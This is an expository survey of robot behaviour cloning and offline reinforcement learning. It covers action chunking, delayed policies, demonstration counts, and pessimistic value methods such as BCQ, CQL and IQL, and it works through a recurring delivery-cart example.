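Even when the data contain several ways of acting, a diffusion model may learn only one. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), each of the ten standard diffusion policies learned a single way, and which one depended on the random seed. A cart policy that did this would deliver either every parcel or none, depending on its seed.

### Predicting several actions at once

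Action chunking means that a policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes some or all of them before using a new observation. It spread through robotics from 2023 with two systems, ACT and Diffusion Policy. ACT is a transformer that learns from the demonstrations without pretraining on other robot data.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested the usual explanations for why chunks help. They trained diffusion policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, to predict 20 actions from one observation. They then measured how well these policies predicted each action in held-out demonstrations from more and less recent observations.

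The observation from ten steps earlier, or half a second at 20 steps per second, was the best predictor of the person's action. An older image could not be more informative than the current one if the action depended only on the current state and the current image showed that state. Lazzati and colleagues cite evidence that people update visually guided movements only two to ten times a second, so an action may respond to something the person saw several steps earlier.

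This suggested a simpler policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, this delayed policy succeeded in 94.0% of trials, compared with 89.2% for chunks and 68.9% for an ordinary policy that chooses one action from the current observation. The delayed policy makes as many decisions as the ordinary one and never commits to a sequence of actions, so making fewer decisions or keeping successive actions consistent can't be why chunks do better than the ordinary policy on these tasks.

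Dependence on the past explained only part of why chunks helped. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much chunks helped and how much better an old observation predicted the person's action than the current one did. Chunks sometimes helped a great deal even when the current observation predicted the action just as well.

Using an older observation can also reduce compounding error. The robot has had less time to drift from the recorded states when the observation is made, so a prediction based on it can be more accurate. Lazzati and colleagues proved worst-case bounds for systems in which an error in the state or the action changes the next state by no more than the size of that error. The two errors can add up, so an ordinary policy's error can double at every step and grow as 2ᴴ over H steps. With a delay or an executed chunk of k steps, the growth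 is at most of order (k + 1)^(H/k), provided that the policy predicts well that far ahead. For H = 20 and k = 5, 2ᴴ is about a million and (k + 1)^(H/k) is 1,296.

Delayed policies did not match chunks in every test. The team also ran tests on Robomimic, a benchmark with demonstrations from skilled operators. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | One action, current observation | Chunks | One fixed delay | Random delay at each step | Average over delays |
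|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 86.0 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to what they call implicit ensembling. An ensemble is a group of models whose combined predictions tend to be more reliable than a single member's. A model that predicts 20 actions learns to predict each recorded action from 20 different observations, from the current one to the one 19 steps back, so it contains something like 20 delayed policies. Executing a chunk uses several of these policies in turn, while a fixed delay uses only one.

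To test this, the team chose a random delay at every step and executed the matching prediction. This policy doesn't follow a sequence of actions, but it came within about 3.5 points of chunks on every benchmark. It also matched or beat chunks on three tasks with a real robot arm, each with 50 demonstrations and 50 trials per method. The researchers conclude that implicit ensembling, together with delays and reduced compounding error, "almost fully explains" the success of chunks.

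The Tool Hang result doesn't fully fit this account. Ordinary ensembles often work by averaging, and across the Robomimic tasks the averaged predictions were closer to the held-out actions than the chunks were. Yet averaging succeeded in only 42.2% of Tool Hang trials. The experiments show that using many delays helps, but not why choosing among them at random works so much better than averaging them.

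An explicit ensemble of several chunking models, trained separately on the same demonstrations, did better still. It raised the success rate from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang and from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport. This takes more computation but no new data, so it suits learning from a fixed dataset.

The results apply to robots that receive 15 to 20 commands per second. At 50 to 60 commands per second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as policies that used chunks. Performance improved significantly when the team treated every five successive actions as one, perhaps because a person makes decisions much less often than the computer records actions.

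### How long to act without looking

A robot can't react to anything that happens while it executes a long chunk of actions. Two studies reach conflicting conclusions about what makes up for this drawback when the demonstrators are not people.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the benefit of chunks does not depend on human habits. Their theorem shows that chunks can prevent exponential error growth when the demonstrator's action depends only on the current state. The policy must execute several actions between observations, since predicting several and executing only the first gives no protection. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability, so short chunks can be enough. In an experiment on Tool Hang with 100 demonstrations and full state information, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success.

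Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that dependence on the past matters much more. They trained diffusion policies to predict 15 actions from the two latest images, and varied how many of those actions the robot executed. On a simulated furniture task, policies trained on human demonstrations did best when the robot executed a medium number of actions. Policies trained on a script that used only the current and previous states did best when the robot executed one action before predicting again from new images.

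The researchers then added human-like habits to the script, such as pauses whose length was hidden from the policy and repeated attempts to align a table leg. Policies again worked best when they executed a medium number of actions between observations. Those that observed after every action often got stuck, repeatedly aligning the leg without inserting it. In three other tasks, replacing human demonstrations with scripted ones also made it best to observe after every action.

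Compounding error had a smaller effect. With only 100 demonstrations from the plain script, executing four actions was best, as expected from Zhang's argument, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more. Zeng and colleagues also ran three rounds of a method like DAgger, adding 40 expert corrections per round. The corrections improved basic skills, but for the human-like script they did not noticeably change the best number of actions to execute.

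Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang's Tool Hang result came from either a small dataset or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. Removing such an expert's failed runs can make its remaining actions depend on the past. Neither explanation has been tested directly on Tool Hang.

Park and Levine found that both causes contribute. In two OCBench tasks, policies that chose one action at a time almost completely failed even with an unlimited supply of new runs, while policies that executed chunks of 25 actions worked, so a lack of data can't explain the gap. When the script made a new random plan at every step, which removed the dependence on earlier steps, the gap narrowed but did not close. A random delay of up to nine steps also worked well, though not as well as chunks.

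For a fixed record of human behaviour, all four studies support predicting chunks of actions over choosing one action from the latest observation. The best number of actions to execute is harder to find without trials, and Zeng and colleagues report that this number can change success rates by tens of percentage points. The delay at which held-out actions are easiest to predict may be a useful guide to it. Lazzati and colleagues propose choosing delays this way but have not tested the method.

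### Giving the policy a history

A more direct way to handle actions that depend on the past is to give the policy past observations as well. With enough of them, it could determine how long a pause has lasted. In practice, though, adding past observations has often made cloned policies worse.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes one reason a clone can predict recorded actions well but drive badly. In its example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well because the light is on during most of it. But when the clone drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may never start braking. A clone trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on its view of the road and learns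 to brake for pedestrians, so it drives better even though it predicts the recorded actions less accurately.

Previous actions can play the same role as the light. At 20 steps per second, a person's next action is usually almost the same as the last one. A policy that can infer its last action from its history can get a low training loss by repeating it, without learning when to change actions.

More data may not solve this. Park and Levine gave OCBench policies the last 24 states in addition to the current one, and trained them on an unlimited supply of new runs. These policies predicted actions more accurately than policies that saw only the current state, but in some cases they succeeded less often. Causal confusion would explain this, but the cause may instead be that a longer input has more ways to differ from anything in the training data. Park and Levine did not determine which was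 responsible.

Zeng and colleagues had more success with longer histories. On the furniture task, with 200 human demonstrations, it was best to execute six actions at a time when the history was two images, but only one or two when it was 16 or 20. With 1,000 runs from the human-like script, the best long-history policy succeeded in 93.2% of trials, against 90.6% for the best policy with two images. When a real robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best result rose from 75% with two images to 90% with eight, though this difference could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 20 trials. With 12 images, the best result fell to 75%.

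For the furniture and pill tasks, one part of these policies' network processed only the two latest images and another processed the whole history. During training, the program sometimes hid the first part's output so that the policy could not rely on it alone. Since OCBench's policies did not benefit from history even with unlimited data, the different results are more likely due to the network design and the type of input than to the amount of data. Lazzati and colleagues found that, with 50 demonstrations per task, delayed policies did much better than policies with a full history, which typically performed very poorly.

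Giving the clone a history also makes it copy bad behaviour more faithfully. If the cart's history includes the dock it left, the policy learns that people from A always turned right, and it delivers 0% of parcels. Predicting a chunk of two actions at dock A, "forward, right", has the same result. The clone without a history delivered 50% only by accident, and improving on the demonstrators deliberately requires the recorded rewards.

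### Model size and inputs

Copying human demonstrations seems to require larger networks than copying scripted ones. Networks for earlier scripted benchmarks typically have about 0.5 million parameters, and larger ones do little better. On two OCBench tasks, success kept rising as the network grew to about 500 million parameters, even though the policy received the exact positions of the objects rather than images.

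Park and Levine considered whether large networks were needed because the policies were flow models, which may require more capacity than other models. They trained an alternative that converts actions into a sequence of symbols and predicts the symbols one at a time. Small models did better with this method than with flow, but success still increased with model size. The need for large networks therefore comes at least partly from the behaviour being copied.

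The form of the inputs also matters, even when their content is the same. When Park and Levine multiplied the position coordinates in the input by 0.1 or by 10, training and held-out losses hardly changed, but success rates differed substantially. The policies acted differently in the states they reached themselves. The error in those states, measured against the actions the script would have taken, predicted success better than the losses did, but it cannot be calculated from a fixed set of human demonstrations.

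### When to stop training

A policy trained to copy demonstrations can keep improving after its loss on held-out data starts to rise. In most machine learning, that rise is a sign to stop, because the model has started to memorise its training examples. On two OCBench tasks, with 30,000 and 10,000 runs, the success rate was much higher at the end of training than when the held-out loss reached its minimum. Researchers had already reported the same pattern in robot data collected from humans.

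Training on a larger dataset could make a policy worse. On one task, policies trained on 50,000 runs did worse than policies trained on 10,000, and on another, 30,000 runs did worse than 10,000. The differences were small but statistically significant, and Park and Levine averaged them over four independently drawn datasets of each size. Earlier researchers who saw this effect in driving and robotics suspected that their larger datasets had a different mix of examples. In OCBench, the larger and smaller datasets came from the same script with the same settings, so the effect can occur without a different mix.

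Park and Levine tested two explanations, and neither was sufficient:

- **The wrong loss.** The flow loss measures errors in the predicted directions rather than in the final action. Errors in the action itself matched success more closely, but they levelled off while success kept rising, and they did not account for the harm from larger datasets.
- **Too small a network.** Models four times larger, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal.

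The remaining explanation is that memorisation keeps the policy close to the recorded runs. A policy that reproduces the most similar recorded movement may drift less than one that blends many movements. Park and Levine have only indirect evidence for this.

Despite their results, the last saved version of a policy, or checkpoint, may not be the best. In *DexSuite* (2026), researchers trained ACT on 50 human demonstrations per task and tested it every 50 passes through the data. The last checkpoint was the best in only 2 of 14 cases. Part of this was luck, because the winning checkpoints scored 7 percentage points lower on average when retested. Success can rise over training as a whole and still vary considerably between neighbouring checkpoints. Choosing among them without running trials is a separate problem.

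### How many demonstrations are enough

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how success on one real task depends on the number of human demonstrations. An operator recorded a low-cost robot arm picking up a green ball and putting it in a basket, with two red balls on the table as distractions. Cowling trained four policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of these demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy had no pretraining on other robot data, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had been pretrained on large robot datasets. The table gives the number of successful trials.

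| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The stage at which ACT failed changed with the number of demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations, it usually closed the gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most trials but often lost it. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 trials and seldom dropped it. Pretraining gave π0.5 a large advantage with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but no measurable advantage with 100 or more.

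The upper end of these curves is hard to interpret. Each policy trained for the same number of steps however much data it had, so ACT trained on each image about 130 times with 12 demonstrations and eight times with 200. The policies with more data may have needed longer training. Differences of less than about 25 percentage points between two groups of 40 trials could also be due to chance.

How Cowling adapted π0.5 affected success more than the amount of data did. Training a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.07% of the model, produced 4 successes in 110 trials, while training the whole part of the model that produces actions resulted in 130 in 200. The small set may have needed different settings, since a learning rate ten times higher improved one version from 0 to 5 successes in 10 trials.

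Another failure came from the operator's habit of pausing, typically for 2.8 seconds, before moving the arm. Diffusion Policy learned to stay still and never started in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the pause from the demonstrations, the policy failed to start in 15 of 150 trials. The table shows the results from the trimmed data. SmolVLA, which was trained on the untrimmed demonstrations, never started in 94 of 200 trials.

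Chunk length may help explain why Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA froze. Both predicted about 1.6 seconds of actions at a time, so the chunk they had to copy at the start of a demonstration contained no movement. ACT predicted 3.3 seconds, long enough to include the first movement, and it always started. But π0.5 also predicted about 1.6 seconds and never froze, so chunk length can't be the full explanation. Removing the pause is still an easy fix, and it works on demonstrations that have already been recorded.

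Cowling's study covers one task and one operator, and the number of demonstrations needed varies between tasks. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), ACT succeeded in 27% of trials with 50 demonstrations and 44% with 100, and reached 100% only with 297.

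## Using recorded rewards without new trials: offline reinforcement learning

Cloning treats good and bad recorded actions alike. Offline RL uses rewards to separate them, so its results depend on how well those rewards measure success.

### Where the rewards come from

Few recordings of people have a reward for every step. A game or simulator can calculate a score as a person plays, but many logs have at most one label per run, such as whether the patient survived or how many stars the customer gave. If the runs have no labels, someone has to add them later, either by watching every run and marking the successes or by marking a few hundred and training a classifier to label the rest.

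A success label usually becomes a reward of 1 on the last step and 0 on all the others. The discount factor γ then gives fast successful runs a higher return than slow ones, so γ should be close to 1 if speed doesn't matter.

Some labels will be wrong. Random errors have little effect on how actions that people took often compare with each other. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, an action that succeeds 80% of the time gets an average label of 0.74, and one that succeeds 40% of the time gets 0.42. The better action still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. For a rare action, a single error can badly distort the average. If someone took a bad action only once, in a run wrongly marked as a success, its average label is 1, the highest possible.

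Systematic errors in reward labels do not average out. Suppose a classifier counts a parcel as delivered whenever the cart comes back empty, and turning right at the junction tips the parcel into a ditch. All ten runs then count as successes, so turning left and turning right get the same value, and more runs of the same kind would not change that. Plain cloning does not use the labels, so these errors do not affect it.

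Offline RL needs rewards only for steps already in the record, so a person can check a sample of the reward labels before training starts. In online RL, a policy can keep reaching new states where the reward classifier is wrong.

### The Bellman update and extrapolation error

The Bellman update turns the recursion for Q\* into a training procedure. For each recorded step, with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, the program calculates a target:

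y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

It then adjusts Q(s, a) to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. If the run ended at that step, the target y is just r. Implementations that use a neural network for Q usually compute the target with an older copy of the network, so that the target does not change with every adjustment.

For the cart, the first round of updates gives "left" at J a value of 1 and "right" a value of 0. The second round gives "forward" at dock A a value of 1, the highest value at J. Information about a reward therefore moves back one step per round, so a single label at the end of a run can affect the value of the first action.

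The maximum includes actions, such as "straight" at J, that nobody took. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error. Missing data are one cause, and chance is another. If an action has varying results and the record contains it only twice, the recorded results may be far from typical. The network also trains most on the steps that are most common in the record, and the new policy may take different ones. These errors can make an estimate too high or too low, but the maximum favours those that are too high, and without new trials nothing corrects them.

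Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two DDPG learners trained on the same data at the same time, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, DDPG trained on a million steps from an expert program. It soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. Records of an expert program, or of skilled, consistent people, contain few poor actions, so they give a learner little evidence about which actions are poor.

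Large and varied datasets can reduce the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found extrapolation error in Atari games too, but it cites an earlier study in which standard algorithms did about as well offline as online. That study used the entire 50-million-step training history of another program, including its early mistakes, whereas few human records contain so many bad attempts.

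### Solving the cart problem

The simplest way to use rewards is filtered cloning, which clones only the best-scoring runs. For the cart, these are the five successful runs, all from dock B. The clone learns to turn left at J but has no data for dock A, where the cart will start. If it guesses between "forward" and "reverse" there, it delivers 50% of parcels, the same as cloning all ten runs.

In the failed runs, "forward" leads from A to J. The Bellman update can combine this with the left turn from the successful runs. "Left" at J is worth 1, so "forward" at A is also worth 1, and the resulting policy delivers 100% of parcels. Nobody ever drove from A to J and then turned left, so the policy's route joins parts of different runs, which is called stitching.

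Stitching works here because J is the same state whichever dock the cart came from. If the policy received a history that included the dock, "J after A" and "J after B" would be separate states, and the record would have no left turn from "J after A". A history that helps a clone copy people can therefore make stitching harder. But leaving out the dock is only safe if it doesn't affect what happens after J. If carts from A were too wide to turn left, the estimated value would still be 1, but every delivery from A would fail.

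So far this solution has left out the action "straight". If a neural network gives it a value of 1.3, a plain maximiser goes straight on at J and delivers nothing. It also passes the error back to A, giving "forward" a value of 1.3 there, although no run can earn more than 1.

Pessimism corrects this by subtracting a penalty that is larger for actions with less data. One simple penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the record, counted as at least 1:

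| Action at J | Times recorded | Estimated value | Penalty | Value after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 5 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| right | 5 | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| straight | 0 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

"Left" now has the highest value, and the cart delivers every parcel if it also goes forward at A. Penalties add up along a run, so "forward" is worth 0.55 − 0.45, or about 0.11 when calculated from unrounded values. The untried "reverse" has a penalty of 1, so it would be chosen only if the network's value for it were above 1.11. The size of the penalty matters, because this one would have been too small if the network had given "straight" a value of 1.6 instead of 1.3.

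Counting only works when the exact same states and actions recur, which almost never happens with camera images or continuous controls. Practical methods therefore need other ways to avoid or correct the estimates for unfamiliar actions.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), takes the maximum only over actions that resemble recorded ones. A generative model learns to produce actions like those people took in a given state. To calculate a target, BCQ draws n actions from this model for the next state, adjusts each slightly with another network, and uses the one with the highest Q-value. It chooses actions the same way when the policy runs. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) treats the adjustment as optional.

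BCQ is close to cloning with one draw (n = 1) and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning with very large n and unlimited adjustment. If a good action makes up 2% of what people did in a state, ten draws include it 18% of the time and a hundred draws 87% of the time. More draws also increase the chance of including a strange action whose value the Q-network overestimates.

BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives extra weight to the lower estimate. If the estimates for an action are 0.9 and 0.5, and the lower one has a weight of 0.75, the result is 0.6 rather than the average of 0.7. The estimates tend to differ most where data are scarce, so this weighting is a mild form of pessimism.

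Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning restricted to recorded actions finds the best policy those actions allow, provided the task has finitely many states and actions and each action always has the same result in a given state. From any state in the record, this policy does at least as well as the people did. The guarantee requires that every next state in the record either has a recorded action or ends the run, which is always true of complete runs. In the cart example, the method takes the maximum at J over only "left" and "right", so it delivers every parcel.

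Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler way to stay near the data. Their method, TD3+BC, takes an existing online algorithm called TD3 and adds a cloning term, so that the policy π maximises the average over recorded steps of:

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first part rewards actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises distance from the recorded action a. A larger λ gives the Q-values more weight. The policy also supplies the next action in the Bellman target, so keeping it near the data limits extrapolation error during training. The only other change to TD3 is to rescale each state feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

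As in plain cloning, squared distance favours the average when people did two different things. If the cart's steering g again runs from −1 for left to +1 for right, and the estimated value falls linearly from 1 at left to 0 at right, the best output is g = −λ/4. With λ = 1, the cart steers at −0.25, which is nearly straight, and with λ = 4 it turns left. More caution, meaning a smaller λ, makes the policy worse here.

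Fujimoto and Gu also found that all the offline algorithms they tested produced unstable results. A finished policy's worst run out of ten was often far below its average, and performance varied between checkpoints near the end of training. These variations were much smaller for TD3 trained online. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies had reached states missing from the data. Someone with only a fixed record cannot run trials to choose a good checkpoint or other settings. When Fujimoto and Gu removed small implementation changes from two earlier algorithms, performance dropped sharply on many tasks.

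### Flow-based methods

A flow model can keep left and right as separate actions, whereas minimizing squared distance averages them. However, a flow model is harder to combine with Q-values because it produces an action in several steps. Training it to raise the Q-value requires backpropagating through every step, which is slow.

Flow Q-learning (FQL), from 2025, uses two networks to avoid this. One is a flow model that only learns to copy the recorded actions. The other learns to turn noise into an action in a single step, and its training favours actions that have a high Q-value and are close to what the flow model produces from the same noise. For the cart, noise that the flow model turns into a left turn can still give a left turn in the second network, while training for a high Q-value shifts the right turns towards the left.

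Liang, Liu and Zhang's *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) trains one network to jump directly from any noise level to any lower one, so it can choose an action in one step or several. Two jumps that start at different noise levels but end at the same one should produce the same distribution of results, so training reduces any difference between the two distributions, as measured by the maximum mean discrepancy. With a suitable setting, this statistic compares the averages, spreads and all higher moments of the distributions. For example, always going straight (0) and turning left (−1) or right (+1) with equal chance both have an average steering of 0, but the average squared steering is 0 for going straight and 1 for turning, so the statistic distinguishes them.

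On D4RL, a standard set of offline RL benchmarks, Liang and colleagues report that their method performs comparably to others while using less computation. It is uncertain how much the method would help with human data, because the flow models in Pan's cloning experiments rarely kept alternative actions separate.

### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes how the Q-network trains. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error, and in its common version minimises the average over recorded steps of:

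α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · (Q(s, a) − y)²

The sum covers all available actions a′, a is the recorded action, and y is the Bellman target. The logarithm is large whenever any action has a high value, so minimising it pushes high values down. Subtracting Q(s, a) pushes the values of recorded actions back up.

At J, with values of 1 for "left", 0 for "right" and 1.3 for "straight", the penalty lowers "straight" at a rate of 0.50α and raises "left" at 0.13α and "right" at 0.36α. The squared error pulls "left" back towards 1 and "right" back towards 0. It has no target for "straight", so that value keeps falling until it is no longer the highest.

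A larger α protects against larger errors but reduces the influence of the rewards on the learned values. For the cart, once "straight" is ruled out, the difference in value between left and right settles at about 0.5 with α = 1 and about 0.09 with α = 10, while the true difference is 1. With a very large α, the penalty dominates and pushes a softmax of the Q-values to match how often people took each action. Shurui Liu's notes on a Stanford course describe the result of too much conservatism as "behavior cloning with extra machinery".

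Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the estimated value of a policy, averaged over its actions, is with high probability no higher than its true value. This holds when the penalty lowers the estimates for the actions that the policy itself would choose. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high. A version without the upward push gives a lower bound for every action but underestimates more. The basic proofs assume that every action has some probability of appearing in the record in every state, so they don't strictly cover an action like "straight".

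### Learning only from recorded actions

Another approach never evaluates the Q-network on unrecorded actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a separate estimate, V(s), of how well the better recorded actions do in a state. Their method, IQL, fits V to the Q-values of the recorded actions using an asymmetric squared error, which weights the squared difference by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below V.

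At J, half the recorded actions have a value of 1 and half have a value of 0. With τ = 0.5, the best V is the average, 0.5. With τ = 0.9, it is 0.9, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. Rare actions have less influence on V. If only one in ten people had turned left, τ = 0.9 would give a V of 0.5.

The target for Q is then r + γV(s′), so "forward" at A gets a value of 0.9. The target doesn't depend on the network's value for "straight", however high that is. Keeping V separate from Q also avoids rewarding luck, because Q averages over an action's possible results before V favours the better actions.

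The last step is cloning with each recorded action weighted by exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))), where Q − V is called the advantage. With β = 0, this is ordinary cloning. With β = 3, a left turn at J has 20 times the weight of a right turn, and the policy turns left 95% of the time. At A, the policy always goes forward because that is the only action recorded there, so it delivers 95% of parcels.

One-step improvement is a simpler relative of IQL. *Expert or not?* (2025) describes it as fitting the Q-values of the people's own behaviour and then weighting the recorded actions by advantage. In effect, it is IQL with τ = 0.5. The Q-values are calculated as if the people's average behaviour continues after the current action, so the method improves each decision without accounting for improvements in later ones.

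This is enough for the cart, which has only one recorded choice to improve. It would fall short if dock A also had a ramp that people had used often, and 60% of the parcels sent down it had arrived. One-step improvement would value "forward" at only 0.5, because half the recorded drivers turned the wrong way at J, so it would choose the ramp and deliver about 60% of parcels. IQL with τ = 0.9 would value "forward" at 0.9 and choose to drive. Kostrikov and colleagues report that one-step methods work well on D4RL's simulated walking tasks but very poorly on its mazes, where the learner has to combine parts of several recorded runs.

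### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned methods train a model to predict the recorded action from the state and the return, which is the total reward the person went on to earn, without using Q-values. To use the model, the programmer specifies a high return, and the model predicts the action that would go with it. The best-known example is Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a sequence of past states, actions and returns. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such methods as sequence modelling.

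For the original cart, the model learns that a return of 1 at J goes with a left turn. But no run from A earned 1, so the data has no example of what to do at A when the requested return is 1. The model may still go forward, since every recorded run from A did. If the model also receives the history, its input at J is new too, because no recorded cart from A had a return of 1 still to come. The data then has no left turn by a cart from A for the model to copy.

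The failure is clearer with the ramp. Every run from A that earned 1 went down the ramp, so a model given a target reward of 1 chooses the ramp and delivers 60% of parcels. It misses the better route because it learns from complete runs, and that route exists only as parts of different runs. For this reason, Kostrikov and colleagues group these methods with one-step improvement.

Random results cause a separate problem. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.8, while another gives 1 in 10% of runs and 0 in the rest. Every run with a return of 1 used the second action, so a model given a target return of 1 will choose that action and average 0.1. A target of 0.8 would work better, but choosing it requires knowing which returns came from luck. Filtered cloning can fail in the same way, because the best-scoring runs include the lucky ones. Methods that estimate Q-values avoid this problem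 when they have enough data, because they average each action's good and bad results.

### What pessimism guarantees

Overestimation can also happen without a neural network. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single decision. One action always earns 0.5. Every other action earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and people rarely took them. If ten of these poor actions appear once each in the record, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them earned 1 and so looks twice as good as the best action.

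The penalty for an action seen n times is √(log(2A/δ)/(2n)), where A is the number of actions and δ sets how often the penalties may be too small. With 11 actions and δ = 0.05, a poor action that earned 1 on its only appearance has a penalty of 1.74, so its value falls to −0.74. If the best action appears 990 times, its penalty is 0.06 and its value is 0.44, so the algorithm chooses it.

For longer tasks, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty in every Bellman update, as in the cart example. If every penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate it corrects, then after enough rounds of updates the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most about twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. This bound holds however little data there is on actions the best policy never takes.

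The best policy for the cart goes forward at A and left at J. With 500 recorded runs from each dock instead of five, the penalties on these two actions would be 0.045 each, and the learned policy would lose at most 0.18. With five runs, the limit is 1.79, which is uninformative because a run is worth at most 1. The guarantee would not have applied to "straight" anyway, because its estimate was 1.3 too high and its penalty was only 1. The policy still chose correctly, but this was not guaranteed. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoid such errors by not using a network to guess the values of unrecorded actions.

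The amount of data the method needs depends on C\*, a coverage measure also called the concentrability coefficient. It compares how often the best policy takes each step with how often that step appears in the record. The best cart policy spends half its steps on "forward" at A and half on "left" at J. Each makes up five of the 20 recorded steps, or a quarter, so C\* is 2. Filtering out the failed runs removes every step at A, which makes C\* infinite.

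Leaving out constants and logarithms, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that with S states and N recorded steps, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most:

√(S · C\* / ((1 − γ)⁵ · N))

Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data, and a record with twice the C\* must be twice as large to reach the same shortfall. If the record comes almost entirely from the best policy, the shortfall falls much faster, in proportion to 1/N. The programmer does not need to know C\* in advance. The proof also works for comparison policies other than the best one, so if the record covers only a moderately good policy, the result should be nearly as good as that policy or better.

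Under this bound, increasing the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100 requires 1,000 times as much data to keep the shortfall at the same share of the maximum return. Rashidinejad and colleagues believe that two changes to the algorithm would reduce this to a factor of 10, in line with their lower bound for any method. They would make the penalty depend on how much the results vary and add a technique that makes the estimates less noisy. The bound's constants are also large. In the version they analyse for long tasks, the penalty on an action stays above the highest possible return until the record contains that action well over 10,000 times. Practical methods use much smaller penalties and lack this guarantee.

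### What good coverage does not guarantee

The bound also grows with the number of states, which is too large to count when each state is a camera image. A neural network has to generalise from the recorded states to similar ones. In ordinary prediction, this works if the network can represent the right function and there are enough examples. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) that the equivalent conditions are not enough for offline RL.

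In their example, the learner chooses between a safe option worth 3/8 and a gamble. The gamble leads to one of a huge number of intermediate states, and then to a win worth 1 or a loss worth 0. The task has two versions. The gamble wins a quarter of the time in version 1, so the safe option is better, and half the time in version 2, so the gamble is better. The learner has only two candidate Q-functions, one correct for each version, and needs to pick the right one.

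The record also contains intermediate states that the gamble can never reach. These lead either to a loss or to a third result whose reward is missing from the record. The learner has no information about which intermediate states are reachable.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that the gamble can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a win from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
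| Chance of the third result from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded steps from intermediate states: wins | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Recorded steps from intermediate states: third result | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Recorded steps from intermediate states: losses | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The totals are identical in the two versions, so the learner needs to see the same intermediate state more than once to tell them apart. A state that has led to a win must be reachable, so how often it leads to another win shows which version is real. With enough intermediate states, repeats are very rare.

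Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed an example in which the recorded data cover every possible policy well, with no ratio of the kind used in C\* above 16. They proved that any algorithm still needs a number of recorded steps at least proportional to the cube root of the number of states. The difficulty comes from the inclusion of irrelevant states in the data, which they call over-coverage. A more complicated example shows that the difficulty can persist even when all the data come from policies acting in the task. Any algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the effective horizon.

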